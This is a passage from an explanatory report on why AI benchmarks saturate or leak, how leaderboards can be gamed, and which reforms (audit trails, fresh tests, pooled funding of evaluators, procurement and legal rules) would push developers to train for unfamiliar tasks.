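Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied, and the researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculated SE with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself.

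Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula treats the test as if it had 20 questions, which gives R = 0.39 and S = 0.86, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 400 questions, R is 1.7 and S is only 0.05. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although their ranking by saturation changed little. The researchers also found that larger tests are less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, since more questions reduce SE.

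Researchers found more saturation among older benchmarks, but the simple trend was modest and not statistically significant. They cited ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

A larger study could show whether hidden tests saturate more slowly, but it would not settle whether hiding the questions works. Hiding them is meant to prevent contamination, and even an uncontaminated test will saturate once the best models are good enough at its task.

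### What these tests show about current models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 calculations in TheoPhysEval, for under $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. The model's score is strong evidence that the best models can do more than recall published answers.

The problems are close to published work, though. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. One problem is a four-dimensional version of a black-hole calculation that a paper had already done in five dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas and got it wrong, so the change was large enough to expose a model that copied the method without adapting it.

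Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. Many of the problems require formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of it. They also couldn't rule out leaked answers, because some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions. They stress that the problems leave out much of a physicist's work, which is choosing a worthwhile question and turning it into a calculation.

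Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly but remain much lower. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agent fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on physics calculations and 21% on freelance projects, so the first score would have been a poor guide to the second, even though both tests used original material. Each physics problem in TheoPhysEval is a complete question with one checkable answer, while freelance work has to meet a client's standard. Distance from the training data may not fully explain the gap, because the projects could also be harder. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is equally hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether models became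 better at unfamiliar work or developers trained them on similar projects.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September.

Part of that last jump came from a change in the test's settings. Under the standard settings, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative settings add its developer's features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard settings had lowered GPT-5.6's scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard settings and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. Even the lower score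 is a large improvement on July's.

The settings also affect the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores under the standard settings, and the foundation's results page lists the higher ones.

| Model | Standard settings | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard settings are better for comparing models on equal terms, while the developer's features are closer to what a customer would use. With either setup, the games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

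The private set is a useful check on ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning programs can run offline, so no commercial developer had to receive the questions. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the semi-private set. Chen's result shows that a program can solve most of these puzzles without leaked questions, though it can't show whether leaks contributed to GPT-6.2's score.

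### What secrecy costs

A tester who sends hidden questions to a company's servers has to trust the company not to keep them. ARC Prize requires every developer it tests to agree to retain no data, and it turns off web search because a model's search queries could reveal the puzzles. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. Its main leaderboard accepts commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that such a company is under pressure to make models that work well beyond benchmarks. This rule can keep smaller developers off the leaderboard. ARC Prize also takes donations from AI companies, but it names its donors and gives them no access to the hidden tasks.

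Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. When Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra's answers, they thought it had failed several more problems than it had. They then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right each time. Experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found broken evaluations. Chandra and colleagues have published their problems, so anyone can now look for remaining errors, but developers can also train on them. A test builder who keeps the questions hidden has to find the errors alone, as Epoch AI did when it corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's original problems.

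Hidden sets are often small, because original questions are expensive and builders can't easily replace any that leak. A score of 50% on the 20 problems in FrontierMath's holdout has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. The hidden sets in ARC-AGI-2 have 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so Chen's 91.25% has a margin of about 5 points. The 95% interval for Astra's score of 49 out of 50 runs from about 89% to nearly 100%.

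These margins don't include variation between runs, and many testers run a model only once. In TheoPhysEval, GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it, largely because an early sign error spread through a linked group of problems. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 35.2% under the standard settings with no extra reasoning and 17.5% with a little. More runs would show whether such odd results are due to chance, but each of the two Astra runs cost at least $38,000.

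### The ladder rule

A developer can learn about a hidden test from its scores alone. Suppose a contest asks for 4,000 yes-or-no answers and reports the percentage correct. An entrant can submit random answers again and again, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. This works because each of those sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions would produce a combined entry that scores about 57% on the hidden test but still 50% on fresh questions.

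Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simple defence. The organiser displays each entrant's best score and changes it only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again. With a step of one percentage point, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
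| 3 | 69.2% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.8% | 73% |

The entrant can't tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse, so neither result helps with the majority-vote trick. If an entrant makes 10,000 submissions instead of 100, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows about tenfold, while the guaranteed limit on the error under the ladder rule grows by only about a quarter.

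Choosing the step is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. They attacked a simulated leaderboard of 4,000 answers with random submissions. Ordinary scoring gave badly inflated scores, while the ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance. They then applied the ladder to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Only a few places in the top ten changed, so the ladder does little harm to honest entrants.

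The problem may also be smaller in practice than the attack suggests. Roelofs and colleagues found that Kaggle scores typically dropped by less than a percentage point on private data. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because entrants who act only on clear improvements are in effect already following the rule. ARC Prize uses a stricter method. In its 2025 contest, entrants saw running scores on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize reported results on the private set only once, after the contest closed.

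An entrant with several accounts can weaken the ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed to keep scores accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser would therefore have to count all of a developer's model variants as one entrant, including any tested under other names.

The rule also does nothing about training on the test task. If a developer trains a model on thousands of new grid puzzles and its score on the hidden puzzles rises by ten points, the ladder will correctly show the improvement.

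## Changes that would reward tests farther from training

The ladder rule limits what developers can learn from their scores, but it doesn't change which skills are worth training. Truong and colleagues treat evaluation as a game to work out when developers would expect to gain commercially from training for unfamiliar tasks.

### The game between evaluator and developer

The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate scores. The developer then picks a model, knowing these rules, and the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest published score, while the evaluator wants the model that does best on average over every task that matters to society, weighted by how often people need each one. Neither side knows all of these tasks.

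If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer gets no credit for improving the model at anything else. Suppose the set contains only school arithmetic, and the developer has the budget for one more round of training. That round could raise the model's score by 4 points on arithmetic or by 10 points on supply orders. The developer will choose arithmetic, even if schools need both skills equally.

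Now suppose the evaluator will draw one task at random from a hidden pool after the developer has chosen its model. If the developer thinks arithmetic and supply orders are equally likely to come up, the arithmetic training is worth 2 points on average and the supply-order training 5. Truong and colleagues prove that the developer does best by training for all the tasks it believes the evaluator might draw, weighted by their probability. Because the developer can't see the pool, it may train for supply orders even if the pool doesn't include them.

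### How many tasks to draw

A score based on one task is too noisy to be much use, so evaluators will want to draw more. If a model's scores on individual tasks have variance σ², its average over k tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, as long as the pool is much larger than k. But the developer sees the drawn tasks after each round and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues show that after t rounds the loss to society is at most

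4B × kt / (kt + N).

The loss is the gap between the best model for society and the one the developer chooses. N is the number of possible tasks, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. If a model can score anything from 0 to 100 on a task, B is 100 points. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 rounds, the evaluator faces this choice:

| Tasks drawn per round | Tasks the developer has seen | Limit on the loss | Variance of each score |
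|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4B × 200/1,200 = 0.67B | About σ²/20 |
| 5 | 50 | 4B × 50/1,050 = 0.19B | About σ²/5 |

If σ is 20 points, the standard error of a score is about 4.5 points with 20 tasks and 8.9 points with 5. An evaluator who draws only five tasks reveals fewer of them but can't reliably distinguish two models ten points apart.

The loss can never be larger than B, so the formula gives no information once its result exceeds B. This happens when the number of tasks the developer has seen exceeds a third of the total. In the example, it happens in the 17th round at 20 tasks a round and in the 67th at five. The formula is also looser than necessary. A more careful version of one step in the proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which halves both limits.

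### What the limit assumes

The calculation assumes that the developer's first guess about the pool matches what society needs. If it doesn't, society can lose out before the developer has seen any tasks. For a one-task draw, the limit is 4B times the share of probability that would have to move for the guess to match society's needs. Suppose a developer expects 60% of the tasks to be about coding, but coding makes up only 35% of what people need. The share is then at least 0.25, so the limit is at least B.

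Developers may well be that far off. They know what earlier benchmarks tested and what a program can grade, so they would expect more coding problems and multiple-choice exams than supply orders. But they also see their customers' requests, so they may know more about people's needs than an evaluator does. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs can't always be measured.

The developer must also hold its first guess firmly. The calculation gives that guess as much weight as 1,000 observed tasks. At a weight of only 100 tasks, the limits after ten rounds would be 2.67B and 1.33B, so neither would give any information. The figures show how the number of tasks affects the trade-off, but they don't predict how much society would lose.

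Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro. The evaluator started with only tasks that used four of the eight underlying skills. When the evaluator never corrected its choice of tasks, the loss kept growing, and drawing more tasks made it grow faster. When the evaluator kept adding weight to neglected areas, the loss rose at first and then fell, staying below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the formula allows. However, the simulated developers followed the model's assumptions, so the results don't show how companies would respond.

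Correcting a pool of benchmarks is slow in practice. HELM, a collection run by Stanford researchers, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

A hidden pool also makes it harder to hold the evaluator to account. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety benchmarks should be public and easy to interpret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to produce key documents about its confidential testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. UK AISI summarises a compromise from Canada's AI safety institute, in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive datasets. Outsiders could then at least judge whether the pool covers the right kinds of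 work.

### Registering every submission

Singh and colleagues criticise Arena for letting developers test many private variants and retract the scores they don't like. An operator could instead register each variant before testing it and publish every score. Developers would gain less from testing 27 variants, because readers would see that the best score was one of 27. The register would cost little, but an operator that charges for tests might lose business.

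The evidence for this change is indirect. Calculations and simulations show that choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, but they don't show how developers would behave if they had to register. LayerLens' *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage* reports LMArena's point that final scores are public. Readers still need the unpublished scores to interpret the final one.

More seriously, developers could try their variants on a private panel of voters and register only the winner. They could also register variants through a partner. The rule would still stop them from picking the luckiest of many Arena scores, provided the operator counted partners' entries as theirs. Developers could reasonably object to revealing unreleased products to rivals, but the operator could publish those scores under code names.

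### Audit trails for leaderboards

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests check for, what the builders did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a separate score for that part.

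Benchmark builders would pay for most of these changes, and developers whose scores depend on faulty or leaked tasks would be worse off. Buyers have the most to gain. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model.

Developers already publish some of this information. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with a warning about memorisation, and that Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. But OpenAI didn't release its labels for individual tasks when it withdrew its support for the benchmark, so other people can't easily recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. At the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI also reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing what the test contained or how it had checked the test. Ganhotra wants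 the same rule to apply to internal tests.

A builder could satisfy the rule with a long document that omits the most damaging checks, so someone else would need to inspect the trail. Publishing labels for every task would also give developers more information about the test. Even if the builder keeps the trail honestly, the test can still be very close to the training data. Readers would then have a more accurate view of that test, but developers would have little reason to try one farther from the training data.

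### Scores by distance from training

Developers could group test items by their similarity to the training data and report a score for each group instead of one overall score. A model that did well only on the most similar items would then lose its advantage. There is fairly good evidence that this matters. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the coding problems most and least similar to their pretraining data. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, since common problems are often easier, but an average over all the problems would hide the gap.

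Runs N' Poses already reports results this way for protein structures, where the training data are public. The developer of a commercial language model would have to search its own data, and could choose a measure that makes the test look farther from the training data than it is, such as one that counts only identical wording as a match. An outside auditor with access to the data could choose the measure instead.

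Developers will object that this access exposes trade secrets. They can also fairly object that no single number can measure how far a test is from the training data. A report could instead describe the distance in words, such as "same task, new items" or "new setting of use", and give a score for each category.

### Fresh tests for a frozen model

A developer could deposit a fixed version of its model before anyone writes the questions, so the model could not have been trained on them. CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, prevents contamination in a similar way. Developers could no longer gain from training on leaked questions, and evaluators or their funders would pay for the new ones.

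Reviewing 500 new tasks would cost about $215,000 at GDPval's estimated rate of $430 a task, not including grading. Evaluators working quickly would probably also make more mistakes, and they would have to rerun older models on each new test.

How test writers choose questions can also distort the results. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve half of all possible tasks. If the writers keep only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will look far better. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, includes only those that five chosen models had failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any new model.

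Evaluators also need to keep new questions secret while the model answers them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do too little to protect evaluators' secrets. Google DeepMind has since tried a sealed computing environment in which the developer can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

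The outside testers were AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI, and Singapore's AI safety institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons and the Singapore institute. The model was small, and by August 2026 it was also an older one, so the pilot doesn't show that the method is practical for the largest models. The method also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar prompts.

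NIST's AITE programme is trying to widen the range of tasks that models are tested on. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data owners who contribute a dataset choose the task and learn how leading models perform on it. A hospital or school could therefore have models tested on its own work using NIST's infrastructure, without building a testing service. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but it started with three tests and results from one model. PYMNTS reports that NIST warned against assuming early results predict performance across all real-world uses.

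### Proctored community testing

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system modelled on supervised exams such as the SAT. A network of contributors writes secret questions, and every model answers them in the same sealed environment. Before a test, contributors publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, which would reveal any later changes. After the test, other contributors check a random sample. The organisers retire a fixed share of the questions in each round and never use published ones for new scores.

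The system proposed by Wohnig and colleagues gives question writers a reason to work carefully, because their reputation determines how much their questions count, and bad questions damage it. Developers pay for computing and are disqualified if a leak is proven. Wohnig and colleagues intend the system to add to open benchmarks rather than replace them. A prototype website is running, but that doesn't show that the incentives work.

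Contributors could collude with a developer by passing on questions or by writing ones that suit its model. Fear of losing their reputation would discourage this only if the other contributors noticed. A large pool of contributors could still be narrow if many of them worked for AI companies or had similar backgrounds. The hardest practical problem is getting access to commercial models, because their developers won't normally hand them over. Sealed environments like the one in Google's pilot could help if developers agree to use them.

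### Evaluators paid from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a fund that chooses and pays evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would come to about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, similar to the audit fees of large American firms. At the GDPval rate, $10 million would pay for reviewing about 46 sets of 500 tasks, though evaluators would also have to write the tasks and grade the answers.

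The fund mainly changes the evaluator's incentives, since an evaluator would no longer lose a customer by writing a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. They would also rotate evaluators who work with one company for too long. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and spot checks together led pollution auditors to report much more honestly.

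The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) comes closer to Gujarat's system. It proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign the audits neutrally. Companies that expect bad results might not opt in. Companies that do opt in could still influence evaluators by offering them jobs later or lobbying over who gets accredited.

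People also disagree about who is neutral. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. A government that controlled the list could exclude evaluators for political reasons. Assigning audits by lot doesn't help if the list is biased, and it's risky if only a few of the listed organisations can test the most capable models.

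Companies have so far expanded outside testing while still choosing who tests them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are doing more work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, supports such assessments "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

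Evaluators are building their own institutions too. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance for audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, has written a minimum standard for independence, access and transparency. These efforts could make reports more trustworthy, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that giving evaluators access doesn't by itself make their results useful.

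### Credit for new tests and replications

Journals and conferences could give researchers more credit for building an unfamiliar test or repeating an old one with new data. This would change the incentives for academics, who now gain more from a popular benchmark than from checking whether its scores hold on other data. It would take reviewers' time and some journal or conference space, and funders would have to support work that doesn't produce a new model.

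The ImageNet replication shows how useful such work can be, but there is much less evidence that extra credit would produce more studies of that quality. Researchers might respond with hundreds of trivial variations, especially now that language models can write questions cheaply. Reviewers could limit this by asking authors to state in advance how a new test differs from existing ones and which real task its scores should predict. Researchers could then earn credit for showing that a prediction failed.

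New datasets may not be the bottleneck, because experience with HELM suggests that researchers already produce more benchmarks than evaluators can adopt. If so, conferences should give more of any extra credit to replication and maintenance than to new datasets.

### Purchasing and legal rules

A large buyer can change developers' incentives without waiting for a new law. For example, a group of schools could require every bidder to let an outside tester run its model on 500 of the schools' past supply orders. No bidder would be at a disadvantage for taking an unfamiliar test, because its rivals would have to take it too. The schools would pay for the test, but they may save money by avoiding a poor product. NIST's face recognition tests are a good precedent, since developers enter them partly to win contracts.

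Legislators can influence developers that buyers can't, and several proposals would use outside verifiers more. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety goals and licensed organisations compete to check whether companies meet them. Companies would opt in to earn a trusted label and more legal certainty. Fathom promotes this model and is one of AVERI's donors.

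Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Released for discussion in June 2026, it would require developers of large models to have a state-licensed organisation audit them twice a year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes state-level preparations.

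If companies can choose their verifier, the verifiers will compete for customers and may become lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. A law that names a particular test also gives every developer a strong reason to train for it, and officials may take years to replace the test, as they did with Europe's laboratory driving cycle. A better rule would specify how to draw new tasks from the intended use and let the tester choose the tasks.

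### Which changes depend on each other

| Change | Who pays | Evidence that it would help | Easiest way to game it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register every submission | Leaderboard operator | Indirect, from the effect of choosing the best score | Try variants elsewhere first | Little, but it only limits selective reporting |
| Audit trail | Benchmark builder | Audits have found many faulty tasks | Leave out damaging checks | Someone to inspect the trail |
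| Scores by distance | Developer | Large gaps in coding and protein tests | Choose a lenient measure | Outside access to training data |
| Fresh tests for a frozen model | Evaluator or funder | CASP | Train on the same kind of task | Steady funding and varied tasks |
| Community testing | Developers and volunteers | A prototype, without results on incentives | Collude with question writers | Access to commercial models |
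| Common fund and lot | Developers | Gujarat's trial | Influence who gets accredited | Enough evaluators and unfamiliar tests |
| Publication credit | Conferences and funders | Useful replications, but little on incentives | Publish trivial tests | Reviewers who value replication |
| Purchasing and legal rules | Buyers, developers or taxpayers | NIST's face tests and on-road car tests | Push for a fixed test | Independent testers and fresh tasks |

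Registration, audit trails and publication credit can each do some good alone, and a single operator, builder or conference could start right away. But they mostly give people better information about existing tests. To make developers train for unfamiliar work, evaluators need new tasks of kinds developers can't predict, income that doesn't depend on the results, and a way to get rival developers to take the same test.

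Leaving out any one of these changes weakens the others. Choosing evaluators by lot doesn't move a test farther from the training data. If fresh tests are voluntary, developers who expect to do badly can opt out. A law that requires outside tests but lets each company hire its own tester brings back the conflict of interest.

The schemes under way in 2026 have different parts of this combination. AITE has a neutral tester and hidden data from outside contributors, but developers don't have to enter. The draft Great American AI Act would make audits compulsory, but a developer could pass an audit that included no unfamiliar tasks. A government department could combine some of these parts without a new law by giving AITE a sample of its own work and buying only from developers that enter.
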